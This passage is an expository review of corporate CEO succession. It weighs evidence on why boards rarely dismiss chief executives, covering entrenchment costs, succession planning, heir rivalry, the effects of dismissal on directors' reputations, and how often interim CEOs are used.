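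In the worked example, suppose the incumbent commits the company to a plant that suits only the incumbent's skills. The incumbent's yield drops from 90 to 88 a year, and any successor's drops by 10 a year. Keeping the incumbent is now worth 440, while dismissal by the fully prepared board is worth only 430. The board has the same candidates as before and has watched them just as carefully, but it no longer wants to dismiss the incumbent. Shareholders have lost 40 compared with the 480 they could have had.

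Shleifer and Vishny suggest that boards limit the money available for investment and choose chief executives whose own interests lead them to good projects. They also suggest giving managers some protection from competition for the job, or generous severance pay, so that they have less need to entrench themselves. The case for protection poses a problem for the readiness explanation, because a visible rival raises the standard that the incumbent must meet, and with it the reward for becoming irreplaceable. A chief executive who can meet the standard may work harder, but one who cannot has a strong reason to build the plant.

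Replacing a manager can be expensive even without such scheming. The paper *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* starts from the fact that a new manager's results partly reflect the old manager's decisions, which makes it difficult to reward the new manager for good work. A company may therefore do better to keep the old manager and offer new incentives, even after poor results.

### The crown-prince problem

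A ready successor can also endanger the ruler. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952, and Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) described it among European monarchs in *Delivering Stability*. An heir who will take power when the ruler dies has a reason to take it sooner, and being heir brings the allies and resources to do so. A ruler without an heir is also at risk. Supporters cannot count on rewards after the ruler's death, so they prepare for the struggle that will follow and may be tempted to move against the ruler first.

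Kokkonen and Sundell, following the economist Gordon Tullock, argue that the best heir is much younger than the ruler, because a young heir can wait and still expect a long reign. The ruler's eldest son usually fits, while a brother or a general is often too old to be patient. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), most of today's authoritarian rulers would rather not groom a successor.

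A leader can sometimes benefit from naming an heir. Konrad and Mui (2015), in *The Prince*, analyse a contest for power that can continue indefinitely. Appointing a successor makes that person a more dangerous rival (the elevated threat effect), but the successor may also protect the ruler against other challengers (the barrier effect). The ruler gains when the protection is worth more than the added danger. Similarly, in a company, an heir apparent who is loyal to the chief executive may discourage other ambitious executives. That would make the chief executive safer and might leave the board with fewer people to choose from.

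### When the board chooses the heir

An autocrat who decides to have an heir endangers himself, but when a company's board does so, the danger falls on the chief executive. A board that really controls the appointment has little to fear from a coup, because the heir cannot seize a post that only the directors can award. Shareholders also welcome some danger to the incumbent, because it makes the threat of dismissal credible.

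In *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2024), an earlier version of the model described above, the chief executive can sabotage the successor, for instance by refusing to mentor them. The sabotage occurs even though the board makes every appointment and acts only for shareholders. A chief executive on a fixed wage weakens the successor, but not so much that the board would bring in a stronger outsider.

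The board's response to sabotage can either protect the chief executive or lead to dismissal. The board expects the chief executive to undermine the next successor too, so it takes longer to replace a weak successor, which entrenches the chief executive further. But it also gains less from waiting to see how a successor develops, so it promotes a good one sooner, and the chief executive can lose the job. Paying chief executives in shares reduces sabotage, because they lose money when the company does. Because a chief executive can undermine candidates, directors need to know them at first hand and have a say in the work they get, as well as control the appointment.

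An heir who gains from the chief executive's failure may also lobby directors, withhold help or give an unfair account of how things are going. The board may then dismiss a leader worth keeping. An impatient heir can also take a job elsewhere, which leaves the company without a ready successor again. Cannella and Shen (2001), in *So close and yet so far*, examined both promotion and departure among heirs apparent and proposed that the balance of power between the chief executive and the outside directors influences which one occurs.

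In the worked example, if rivalry cost the company another 10, the total cost of readiness would double to 20. Readiness would then be worthwhile only if the chance of wanting to dismiss this incumbent were above two thirds. If rivalry cost 20, being able to dismiss the incumbent would never be enough to justify readiness, although it might still be worth having a successor ready in case the chief executive died or quit.

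A board can reduce the friction by agreeing on a retirement date, which gives the heir a reason to wait. It can also develop several candidates without naming a favourite, though they may then compete with each other instead. The least threatening choice is a stand-in who does not want the permanent job. But a stand-in only shortens the vacancy, which in the example was not quite enough to justify a dismissal.

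A board's control is weakest when the successor is one of its own directors, as Hood was at Allegro. The simplest safeguard is for that director to abstain, provided the others can still form a majority. This was possible at Allegro because the other outside director also wanted Klaassen to go.

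## Estimates of what holds boards back from dismissing and from planning

Company accounts do not show the personal cost to directors of dismissing a chief executive (*P* in the dismissal rule), so economists infer it by structural estimation. They build a mathematical model of the board's choice, use it to simulate companies, and adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated companies behave like real ones. Suppose simulated boards that care only about money would dismiss 10% of their chief executives a year, while real boards dismiss 3%. The estimate is the further cost of dismissal that, when added to the model, lowers the simulated rate to 3%.

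An economist needs at least one fact to estimate each unknown. The drop in profits in the year of a dismissal shows roughly what the change costs the company. If that cost is too small to explain why dismissals are so rare, the economist attributes the rest of the board's reluctance to the directors themselves.

### Why boards dismiss so few chief executives

In Taylor's model, the board cannot see a chief executive's ability, and high profits may come from ability or from luck. The board therefore starts by assuming that the chief executive has the average ability of the people it could hire, and revises that estimate each year. It also considers things that have not yet affected profits, such as market share, new projects and how the chief executive spends the day. The board dismisses the chief executive once its estimate is so low that the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost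 of the change.

Taylor took departures between 1970 and 2006 from Forbes magazine's annual list of executive pay, and used Wall Street Journal reports to judge which were dismissals. For the model to match the observed dismissal rate of about 2% a year, replacing a chief executive must seem to cost shareholders at least $200 million, the figure in the published summary. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Taylor gave an average of $1.3 billion. Of this, $300 million is a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and the disruption when a new leader replaces much of the senior team. Because these costs reduce profits, the model can separate them from costs that only directors feel.

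The other $1 billion is entrenchment. It could reflect the stress of a dismissal and the loss of an ally or friend, or directors may care little about shareholder value. The two explanations are indistinguishable in the model because both lead to the same decisions.

In the model, boards without entrenchment would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year instead of 2%, and shareholder value would rise by 3%. This is strong evidence that a lack of ready successors is not the only reason boards dismiss so few leaders. A ready successor mainly reduces the costs of searching and disruption, which are part of the $300 million, and the simulated boards dismiss more leaders even though they still pay that amount in full.

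The extra dismissals raise profitability by only 0.5%. Bad chief executives still do some damage before the board identifies them, companies pay for more changeovers, and the additional people dismissed are, in Taylor's words, "bad but not horrible". Some entrenchment may be worth having. Taylor points out that shareholders might accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive, a choice the model does not include.

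Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500. The boards of the very largest companies may therefore dismiss their leaders about as often as shareholders should want, even if boards elsewhere do not. Taylor suggests that directors of these companies are more in the public eye and care more about their reputations. But large companies also have more senior executives to promote, so succession readiness could explain some of the difference.

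### Adding the decision to plan

Celentano and Mello let the simulated board choose whether to have a succession plan as well as whether to dismiss the chief executive. Their data cover 36,387 company-years at large and mid-sized American companies from 1998 to 2018. To identify plans, they searched the documents that companies send shareholders before annual meetings for phrases such as "succession planning" near a mention of the chief executive. They assume that a plan takes effect the year after a company first discloses it and lapses when the chief executive leaves. By this measure, companies had a plan in 34% of company-years.

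In their model, a company's profitability compared with its industry, *y*, follows

*y = φ · α + (1 − φ) · (last year's y) − c · (1 − χ) + luck*

where *α* is the chief executive's ability and *φ* is how quickly it shows up in profits. The cost of a changeover to the company, *c*, applies only in a year when the chief executive leaves. If the board has a plan and promotes an insider, it saves a share *χ* of that cost, and otherwise *χ* is zero. A plan also gives the board a rough reading of its best internal candidate's ability, which it can use to decide whether to promote that person or hire someone else.

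Celentano and Mello estimate that a succession plan saves a company up to a third of the cost of changing chief executives and removes a quarter of the board's initial uncertainty about an internal successor. But directors behave as if adopting a plan cost 4% of the company's assets, or $84 million at the median company. They also behave as if dismissing the chief executive cost 8.7% of assets, or $187 million, made up of $55 million for the company and $132 million for the directors personally.

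The $55 million is only the first year's loss. With the estimated *φ* of 0.23 in the equation above, about 77% of any shortfall in profits carries over into the next year. If each year counts 90% as much as the year before, as it does for the simulated board, the company's total loss is 8.4% of assets, or about $180 million, which is more than the directors' personal cost. By the same calculation, a plan saves the company nearly $60 million, just under a fifth of all the costs the board weighs before a dismissal. Readiness therefore matters more in this model than it appears to from the headline figures.

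When Celentano and Mello require every simulated board to keep a succession plan, the dismissal rate rises from 2.9% to 4.2% a year and shareholder value rises by 3.1%. The simulation leaves directors' dislike of dismissing people unchanged, so readiness helps even reluctant boards. If boards must also promote an insider, the dismissal rate reaches 4.9%, but the gain in value shrinks to 2.7% because the best available person is sometimes an outsider.

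The 3.1% is probably too high. The model assumes that planning has no drawbacks, so any harm from rivalry between the chief executive and an heir would reduce the gain. Its estimates also imply, implausibly, that a board learns as much about an internal candidate from planning as from about 48 years of profits under that person. Celentano and Mello acknowledge that their simulated boards seem to learn too slowly about chief executives in office, perhaps because they see only profits and none of the other information in Taylor's model. If real boards learn faster, finding out about candidates in advance is worth less to them.

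### When boards choose to be unready

The $84 million personal cost of planning covers directors' unpaid effort, the work of persuading candidates to wait their turn, and the risk of offending the chief executive. If this estimate is even roughly right, many boards are unready because their directors prefer not to plan, so unreadiness and unwillingness overlap as explanations. Directors who avoid planning because it might offend their chief executive can truthfully tell a survey years later that they delayed a change of leader because they had no candidate.

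A search firm could find these directors a candidate once, but they would probably let the next plan lapse. A requirement to keep a plan could do more if directors could not satisfy it with a few sentences of policy, as they can with the New York Stock Exchange's rule.

A board may lack a succession plan for reasons other than reluctance. Geelen and Hajda showed that a board acting purely for shareholders may sensibly delay preparing a successor. Celentano and Mello's model excludes this explanation because it assumes that plans cost the company nothing. In the model, only the directors' personal cost of planning or chance events can explain why a company lacks a plan that would benefit it. A board that plans but does not disclose it also counts as unprepared, which makes directors look more averse to planning than they are.

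The same problem affects Celentano and Mello's estimate of the effect of the SEC's 2009 change, when its staff made it harder for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on succession. They fitted their model separately to the years before and after the change. The personal cost of adopting a plan fell from 4.0% of assets to 1.8%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The share of changeover costs that a plan saves rose from 33% to 42%, but this is well within the margin of error. The directors' personal cost of dismissing a chief executive did not fall.

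They conclude that the SEC's change led boards to adopt more and better plans. But the second period also followed the financial crisis, and comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the crisis from that of the SEC's change. They also say the SEC's bulletin required companies to disclose their plans, when it only gave shareholders more scope to ask. If some companies responded by describing plans they already had, the model would record this as directors becoming more willing to plan.

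### What the inferred cost may include

An inferred cost of dismissal includes everything that discourages dismissal and is missing from the economist's model, so it can be misleading. For example, the unprepared board of the hypothetical company in the previous section had no personal reason to keep the incumbent, who was worth 450. It could expect only 460 from a successor, less 30 for the vacancy, so dismissal was worth 430. An economist who assumed that this board could choose as well as a prepared one would value the successor at 490 and dismissal at 460. The board would then seem to be giving up 10 to protect its chief executive, when it actually lacked good candidates.

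Taylor's model and Celentano and Mello's are both open to this error. So is the model in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025), which extends Taylor's to cover executive pay. In all three, a board that wants a replacement can always draw one from the same pool of talent, however few suitable people are available that year.

Even a moderate shortage of candidates could look exactly like entrenchment. Lyman estimates that, at a median-sized company, a chief executive near the top of the range of ability brings in $155 million a year more than one near the bottom. If the people a board could really hire were worth $23 million a year less than the model assumes, the shortfall would be about a seventh of that difference. Over eight years, roughly the average time in the post, it would have a present value of about $132 million, as much as the whole personal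 cost of dismissal in Celentano and Mello's estimate. This calculation is rough because it combines results from two models.

Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, explains similar behaviour with a cost of switching managers. To avoid that cost, companies keep chief executives they have outgrown or whose talent they no longer fully use. Nickerson estimates the cost at 20% of the median company's annual earnings. It reduces the company's value by 4.8%, about four times as much as simpler estimates suggest, because those estimates leave out the harm from keeping an unsuitable leader. Nickerson treats the cost as a friction in the market for executives, but some of it could be directors' reluctance to dismiss a chief executive.

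In *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, Remesal (2018) uses a model to estimate how many departures were due to poor results, without deciding in advance which were dismissals. The sample covers chief executives appointed at American listed companies between 1993 and 2013. Remesal estimates a dismissal rate of 1.2% a year and a replacement cost of 3.4% of assets, about half of Taylor's figure.

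| Study | What the model assumes about successors | Cost of replacing a chief executive | Directors' personal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Uncertain ability, same pool for every board | About 6% of assets, or $1.3 billion on average | $1 billion |
| Celentano and Mello | Same pool, but a plan helps the board assess one insider | 8.7% of assets, or $187 million at the median company, counting only the first year's loss | $132 million |
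| Remesal | No differences in ability | 3.4% of assets, or $64 million at the median company | Not separated |
| Nickerson | Talent varies, and so do companies' needs | 20% of the median company's annual earnings | Not separated |

Remesal estimates a lower cost of dismissal than Taylor despite finding fewer dismissals. This is probably because the investors in Remesal's model dismiss only to deter chief executives from diverting money, and do not expect a successor to be more able. They gain less from a dismissal, so a smaller cost is enough to discourage them. The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on what the economist assumes a dismissal is for.

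If loyalty to the chief executive accounted for most of the hidden cost, it should be much lower on boards with more independent directors, who have no significant ties to the company or its management. The results are mixed:

- Celentano and Mello find that the personal cost of dismissal is 2.7% of assets at companies with many independent directors and 5.3% at those with few. They sort companies by the number of such directors, though, so the first group probably contains more large companies.
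- Lyman finds that replacing a chief executive costs boards with low independence only about 15% more than boards with high independence.
- Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, models independent directors as both keener to monitor and less averse to dismissing, and still finds that rules setting a minimum number of them have only a modest effect.
- Remesal finds that replacement costs at big companies are 4% higher when the board is less independent. At small companies it is the more independent boards that face higher costs, which Remesal suggests may reflect a lack of suitable substitutes.

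Remesal's result for small companies is the best sign in these estimates that a shortage of candidates is part of the hidden cost. The evidence is indirect because Remesal inferred the shortage from a pattern that entrenchment could not easily explain, rather than counting candidates. Independent boards at small companies might also differ in other ways, such as hiring better people.

Directors' fear of dissenting alone, which Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu modelled, could also explain part of boards' apparent reluctance to dismiss a chief executive. An economist who treats the board as a single person would record that fear as a strong dislike of dismissal, even if every director wanted the chief executive to go.

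Taylor acknowledges, in a passage that Fortune quotes, that the count of dismissals is probably too low. If boards dismiss more people than the data show, a smaller hidden cost is enough to explain their behaviour.

Jenter and Lewellen tested the assumption that a chief executive's ability never changes. They found that departures depend on the last three or four years of performance, and that boards react to new results almost as strongly after ten years as at the start. If ability were fixed, boards should give old results as much weight as new ones and react less to new results over time. One explanation is that a leader's fit with the company keeps changing. A good replacement may then not stay good for long, in which case the standard model would overestimate both the value of dismissal and its hidden cost.

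Celentano and Mello's simulations also understate how poorly companies perform after a dismissal. A year after a dismissal, real companies' profitability was 3.4 percentage points below the model's normal level for their industry, while simulated companies' profitability was only 1.9 points below. Celentano and Mello suggest this may be because their simulated companies are never without a chief executive. If so, the model understates what an unprepared company loses by dismissing its leader, and some of the reluctance they attribute to directors is a reasonable fear of that loss.

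These omissions mostly lead economists to overestimate entrenchment, but it would take many of them to explain away Taylor's result, in which the hidden cost is more than three times the real one. Later studies provide less independent support for that result than their number suggests, because Lyman and Celentano and Mello both build on Taylor's model and use the same sources to decide which departures were forced.

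## Whether boards with a ready successor dismiss poor performers more often

If lacking a successor makes boards reluctant to dismiss a failing chief executive, companies with a credible replacement should do so more readily than similar companies without one. Several studies have tested this by comparing companies. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a successor is ready, so they rely on visible signs, such as an unusually strong executive on the board or a published succession plan.

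### Executives who could take over

In *CEOs Under Fire*, Mobbs (2013) studied inside directors, who are executives with a seat on their own company's board. Mobbs treats those who also sit on other companies' boards as credible replacements for the chief executive. An outside seat suggests that another board thinks highly of the executive. It also brings a reputation and contacts elsewhere, which make the executive less dependent on the chief executive's goodwill. The executive's own board already knows him or her and doesn't need to conduct a search. Inside directors with outside seats were later more likely than other inside directors to become chief executives, which supports the measure.

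Forced turnover followed accounting results more closely at companies with such a director, as the readiness explanation predicts. The chief executive's pay also followed the share price more closely, perhaps because a board with a replacement available can negotiate harder. Mobbs concludes that some insiders strengthen a board's oversight, contrary to the common assumption that executives on a board do what the chief executive wants.

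The link could also run the other way. A board that already doubts its chief executive may give a strong deputy a seat as a first step towards replacing the chief executive. Other companies like to recruit directors who are about to run a large business, so an executive may gain outside board seats because a succession is near. Or well-run boards may both attract talented executives and act on poor results. Mobbs adjusted for the way companies select talented inside directors, and the results held. Such adjustments usually first model which companies have such a director. They are reliable only if some factor influences that choice without directly influencing dismissals, and few features of a board meet that condition.

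If these directors do make boards more responsive, the reason may be that they give the board better information, rather than that they could take over. An executive who does not depend on the chief executive can tell the other directors whether a bad year was bad luck or bad management. The board would then judge its leader better even if this executive never wanted the top job. Studying inside directors who have outside seats but are about to retire could separate the two explanations. If the effect comes from having a replacement, it should be much weaker for them.

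Most boards that dismiss a chief executive do not promote an insider. In the exechange data that Larcker, Tayan and Watts describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, an insider eventually took over after 89% of the voluntary departures, but after only 41% of the departures that looked most like dismissals. A strong insider may still make a board more willing to dismiss its chief executive, even if it ends up choosing someone else, because the board can fall back on the insider if its search fails.

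The supply of outside candidates seems to matter too. In a 1997 paper, Robert Parrino found that boards in industries whose companies closely resemble one another dismissed chief executives more often and were more likely to hire from a rival. Directors have little influence over how similar the companies in their industry are, so reverse causation is less of a worry here than in Mobbs's study. But similar rivals give a board a better basis for judging its own chief executive as well as more candidates, and Parrino's explanation includes both.

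### Companies that disclose a plan

In *CEO Succession Roulette*, Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022) studied 3,280 chief executive departures between 1994 and 2010 at large, mid-sized and small listed US companies. They identified succession plans from companies' filings, much as Celentano and Mello did, and counted a departure as planned only if the company had disclosed a plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the departure. By this standard, 12.9% were planned.

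The published plans describe procedures but never name candidates. First Bancorp's plan, for example, sets out five steps, including defining what leaders the business will need and coaching employees with high potential. A company could publish such a plan and still have nobody ready to take over immediately. Insiders took over in 78% of cases whether or not the company had a plan.

Some evidence suggests that disclosed succession plans reflect real planning. Cvijanović and colleagues summarise a 2018 draft of McConnell and Qi's *Does CEO Succession Planning Create Shareholder Value?*, which used the SEC's 2009 change of policy on shareholder proposals as a natural experiment. The draft found that disclosure was "a credible signal for actual planning" and that it raised the value of some companies. Cvijanović and colleagues themselves find that share prices rose slightly in the three days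 around a company's first disclosure. Investors evidently valued the plans, though perhaps because they expected smoother retirements rather than boards more willing to dismiss a CEO.

When a chief executive left a company with a succession plan, the departure was 6.6 percentage points less likely to be a dismissal. (This appears in the paper as "6.6%", but the regression measures a difference in percentage points.) Since 28% of all departures were dismissals, the reduction is about a quarter. Boards with plans were also 7.1 points less likely to appoint an interim chief executive; the average rate was 20%. The differences were similar, at 5.6 and 8.1 points, when the researchers compared 427 departures from companies with plans to 1,103 from companies without them, in the same industries and years, where the companies looked about equally likely to have a plan.

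The study also roughly measures whether a company had an heir apparent by checking for a president or operations chief younger than the chief executive. Having one made no detectable difference to whether a departure was a dismissal or to whether the board used an interim. The result for interims is surprising, because a board with a true heir should not need one. Presumably, many of these deputies were not ready or were not people the board wanted. Mobbs's measure is stricter because it counts only executives whom another company also valued.

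### How dismissals can be rarer but better aimed

Cvijanović and colleagues compared only chief executives who left. The lower share of dismissals therefore shows how companies part with their leaders, but not how likely a poor performer is to lose the post, so it does not necessarily contradict the readiness explanation.

Planning could reduce the total number of dismissals and still make boards stricter with poor performers. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 companies, and each group has 100 poor performers and 100 departures a year.

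| | Without plans | With plans |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals among the 100 poor performers | 10 | 15 |
| Dismissals among the other 900 | 19 | 7 |
| Dismissals as a share of the 100 departures | 29% | 22% |

Boards with succession plans dismiss fewer leaders overall than boards without them, but are 50% more likely to dismiss a poor performer. Their turnover-performance sensitivity is therefore higher. At their companies, poor performers are about 14 percentage points more likely to be dismissed than other leaders, compared with 8 points at companies without plans.

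A plan could reduce dismissals among adequate performers, because a board that has thought about what it needs may choose someone who suits the company better and lasts longer. In Cvijanović and colleagues' data, new chief executives stayed about 11% longer when they arrived under a plan. The difference seemed to be greatest after a dismissal, but that result comes from comparing the same person at different companies, so it depends on the few people who had led more than one. A long stay could also mean that the new leader had become hard to remove.

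The other possibility is that dismissals still happen but are recorded as retirements. Under Parrino's method, the retirement of a 58-year-old chief executive counts as forced if the company announces it less than six months ahead. A board with a successor in training can agree on a departure date with a leader it wants to replace and announce it eight months ahead, so researchers would record a retirement. A board with no successor may put off the same decision until a crisis, when the departure would clearly be forced. Readiness could therefore reduce the number of recorded dismissals while increasing the number of leaders who leave because the board wants them to.

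### When a company mentions its plan

The rule for counting a departure as planned may also lower the count of dismissals among planned departures. A board that removes a leader in a crisis has little reason to announce that it is following its long-standing succession plan. If it doesn't mention the plan, the study counts the departure as unplanned, even if the plan supplied the successor.

A few such cases would be enough to close the 6.6-point gap in dismissal rates between the groups. About 420 departures counted as planned and 2,860 as unplanned, and roughly 810 of the unplanned departures were dismissals. Moving 35 of those dismissals to the planned group would make the two rates about equal.

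A simpler comparison in the same paper suggests that the rule distorted the results less than this. Dismissals made up 22% of departures at companies with plans and 29% at the others, a gap of 7 points. The comparison covers 520 departures at companies with plans, about 100 more than the strict rule allows, so it probably includes companies that had a plan but did not mention it. However, it does not adjust for the larger size and steadier share prices of companies with plans.

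A removal can also look routine when a company describes it as succession planning. Pfizer had described its succession procedures since 1998, and in 2006 it called its decision to replace its chief executive, Hank McKinnell, "a continuation of that process". Readers could not tell from that phrase how much the board had pressured him to leave.

### The 2006 disclosure reform

The evidence that companies with succession plans respond more to poor results comes from a separate test. Cvijanović and colleagues follow companies year by year, including years in which nobody left, so they can estimate the chance that a chief executive loses the post. In December 2006, the SEC began to require companies to explain executives' pay more fully, including the performance measures and targets behind it. The researchers compare the three years before this reform with the three years after, at companies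 with and without plans.

The table converts their estimates to show how many percentage points the yearly chance of a forced exit rises when performance is 10 percentage points worse.

| Measure of performance | With a plan, before | With a plan, after | No plan, before | No plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share return compared with the market, over two years | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Return on assets compared with the industry | 6.6 | 5.5 | About zero | 2.2 |

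Cvijanović and colleagues argue that boards with succession plans were already prepared to dismiss poor performers, so the reform changed little for them. Boards without plans became more responsive to performance once better measures of it were public.

The figures from before the reform are the best evidence here for the readiness explanation. Companies with succession plans were much more responsive to return on assets than companies without them, and chance could not easily explain the difference. For share returns, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 is well within the margin of error. After the reform, companies without plans were at least as responsive to share returns as companies with them.

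The change has little to do with readiness, because the reform gave no company a successor. Directors probably learned little from it, since boards approve the pay targets themselves. Shareholders learned more, and Cvijanović and colleagues cite research showing that shareholders campaigned more actively over pay after 2006. If directors became stricter because shareholders were watching, that supports the view that boards are unwilling rather than unable to dismiss leaders. The three years after the reform also included the financial crisis, which may have changed how boards treated bad results.

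The test also does not show that the two groups reacted differently. It had only about 2,200 yearly observations of companies with plans, compared with more than 9,000 of companies without. The estimate for companies with plans is so imprecise that the actual change there could have been as large as the change at companies without them.

Boards that adopt plans also differ from other boards in ways that could make them stricter even without a plan. A company whose proportion of independent directors is 10 percentage points higher is about 2.4 points more likely to disclose a plan. Companies are less likely to disclose one if their chief executive has served for a long time or owns many shares. The researchers match companies on these traits but cannot match them on how determined their directors are. Companies with weaker share returns were very slightly more likely to have a plan, which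 is consistent with boards preparing when they foresee a change.

### Which departures were dismissals

Estimates of how many CEO departures are forced can differ widely. Cvijanović and colleagues class 27.5% of departures as forced. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, put the share at 16% of 1,773 departures between 2003 and 2017, from a similar group of companies. Both teams started from Parrino's method, but von Meyerinck and colleagues also require that the chief executive leave the company altogether within a month, apart from any consulting work.

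They added this condition because the people whom Parrino's method labelled as forced out had stayed on as executives or directors for an average of a year and a half. The condition alone reclassified 128 of 411 dismissals as voluntary. Some of those departures were probably amicable, but in others the board may have removed a chief executive and offered a board seat to make the removal easier to accept. A study that leaves these out will miss the dismissals that a well-prepared board is best able to arrange.

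Companies' explanations are little help in telling whether a chief executive was forced out. Larcker, Tayan and Watts, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, compared the wording of announcements with exechange's scores, from 0 to 10, for how likely it was that the board had pushed the leader out. Chief executives who "retired", "resigned" or "stepped down" had scores all along the scale. Only blunt words such as "terminated" or "removed" reliably indicated a dismissal. The scores were spread fairly evenly, with slightly more at the top than at the bottom, so any cut-off between forced and voluntary departures is somewhat arbitrary.

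Jenter and Lewellen show that Parrino's method misses more departures due to poor performance among long-serving chief executives. Under his method, the yearly rate of dismissal falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after 17 years or more, which looks like growing entrenchment. Their own measure, the rate of departures due to poor performance, falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Leaders who have served that long are usually old enough for Parrino's method to count their departures as retirements. Jenter and Lewellen also find that 41% of all departures labelled voluntary were more likely than not due to poor performance.

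If readiness helps boards turn dismissals into retirements, studies that count only forced exits will underestimate its effect. This would apply to both Mobbs's result and the research on plans. A better test would count every departure, whatever its label, and compare whether the total rises more steeply with worsening results at companies that have a credible successor than at those that don't. Jenter and Lewellen's measure would suit this test, though it also counts leaders who quit.

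Their study also contains evidence for the rival view that directors are unwilling to act. Departures due to poor performance increased sharply around corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist investors and the exit of institutional shareholders, and a smaller fall in performance was enough to bring one about. An activist campaign does not usually give a company a stronger deputy, so the boards could probably have acted earlier. Misconduct is less clear evidence, because it can also lower the directors' opinion of their chief executive.

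### What directors lose by dismissing

Directors may have good reason to be unwilling to dismiss a chief executive. Von Meyerinck and colleagues studied outside directors who sat on the boards of at least two companies, one of which had dismissed its chief executive. They looked at each director's next re-election at the other company, where shareholders had no direct stake in the dismissal unless they owned shares in both. They compared 607 such re-elections, following 206 dismissals, with almost 88,000 re-elections of directors who had not been involved in a dismissal.

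The share of votes withheld from these directors or cast against them rose by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The increase was larger than the one that followed a restatement of accounts or a shareholder lawsuit, and about half as large as the one after a bankruptcy. It had not reversed by the third re-election after the dismissal. The immediate damage is small, because a director who wins 93% of the vote instead of 94% still keeps the seat.

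To check whether shareholders were punishing directors for the poor results that led to the dismissal, von Meyerinck and colleagues compared them with directors at companies that had seemed equally likely to dismiss their chief executive but had not. The loss of votes was about the same size in this comparison, so the dismissal itself seems to have counted against the directors. Sudden deaths of chief executives had no such effect, even though they also leave a company without a leader and create a lot of work for its directors.

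The penalty varied with how the board had handled the matter:

- When the board announced a permanent successor along with the dismissal, the increase was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. When it named an interim or nobody, the increase was 1.5 points.
- Dismissals in a chief executive's first three years cost directors almost nothing, while those between the third and thirteenth years cost them 1.7 points.
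- Directors who had joined the board under the dismissed chief executive lost 1.7 points, and those who had joined earlier lost 0.7.

The successor result suggests that having a successor ready may reduce the harm a dismissal does to directors personally, as well as to the company. But the evidence is weak because the difference between 0.8 and 1.5 points is within the margin of error. In a 2021 draft, von Meyerinck and colleagues wrote that only dismissals without a successor in place led to directors losing votes. In the 2023 version, they wrote more cautiously that the increase in opposition to directors was about twice as large in those cases.

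The timing result may matter more to a board deciding whether to prepare a successor. Shareholders seem to accept that an appointment can go wrong, but to blame directors who take many years to correct the mistake. Directors who have a replacement ready in the first three years can dismiss the leader with little damage to their own standing. The longer they wait, the more reason shareholders have to ask why they did not act sooner, which gives the directors more reason to keep waiting.

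Dismissals also affect directors' later careers. In a 2025 summary of the research, von Meyerinck and colleagues report that directors involved in a dismissal are more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who continue tend to lose a seat, usually at the company that dismissed its chief executive, and later gain another at a smaller, less prestigious company. Some directors may have left by choice, so the researchers put more weight on votes than on board seats.

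Keeping a poor performer may harm a director's career more than dismissing one. Ellis, Guo and Mobbs (2020), in *How Does Forced-CEO-Turnover Experience Affect Directors?*, find that directors who have been through a dismissal gain slightly fewer additional board seats, but that directors who fail to dismiss the chief executive of a poorly performing company fare worse. This seems to conflict with the matched comparison of votes, in which the directors who had dismissed someone did worse. The results may differ because shareholders see a dismissal as proof that the board let problems grow, while nominating committees value a director who has shown the courage to dismiss a chief executive.

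Ellis, Guo and Mobbs also find that directors who have experienced a dismissal are more willing to dismiss the chief executives of other underperforming companies. Share prices tend to rise when such directors join the board of an underperforming company. These results fit the unwillingness explanation well. Yet experience may make a dismissal easier to carry out, since a director who has replaced one chief executive knows how long a search takes and which candidates to approach. These directors are also more likely to hire from outside after a dismissal, so they may worry less than other directors about having no successor inside the company.

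## How companies fare under interim chief executives and after delayed replacements

A board with no successor ready can still dismiss its chief executive, because it can appoint an interim the same day and search afterwards. The more an interim period harms the company, the stronger the board's reason to keep a failing leader until it finds a successor.

### How often boards appoint interims

About one in five changes of leader at listed American companies involves an interim, and the share has barely changed since the 1990s. Ballinger and Marcel studied 479 successions from 1996 to 1998 in *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (2010). Interims served in 89 of them (19%), according to He and Zhu's *Do Firms Use Interim CEO Position as a Testing Ground* (2017). The average was 20% in Cvijanović and colleagues' data, which end in 2010, and 22% in Larcker,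 Tayan and Watts's data for 2017 to 2021.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, reports much higher figures for 2025. It counts changes of chief executive at American organisations of every kind, including charities and hospitals. Its *2025 CEO Turnover Report* (2026) lists 2,032 departures, of which only 446 were at publicly traded companies.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' figure for the share of new chief executives who were interims fell as 2025 went on. In April, Slack-Jorgensen's *The Rise of the Interim CEO* (2025) put it at nearly 25%. The firm's *CEO Turnover Surges to Start the Second Quarter* (2025) put it at 18% of 772 new chief executives through the end of April, up from 7% a year earlier. But two versions of the firm's June report, *CEOs Leave at a Faster Clip in June 2025* (2025), give different figures for the first half of the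 year. The web version gives 15%, up from 9% a year earlier, while the PDF gives 33%, which Lichtenberg repeated in Fortune in *The rise of the CEO gig economy* (2025).

The 33% figure is almost certainly a mistake. About 139 interims had taken office by the end of April. If the firm kept tracking appointments at the same rate, it recorded about 340 more appointments in May and June, and two thirds of them would have to be interim for the half-year figure to reach 33%. A half-year figure of 15% would require an interim share of only about 8% in those two months, which is close to the previous year's level. The rise in interim appointments therefore seems to have mostly ended by the spring.

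Korn Ferry's *2025 CEO Succession Study* (2025) gives a separate figure of 33% for companies in the SBF 120, a French share index. Korn Ferry, a search firm, took the number of interims as a sign that boards were unprepared.

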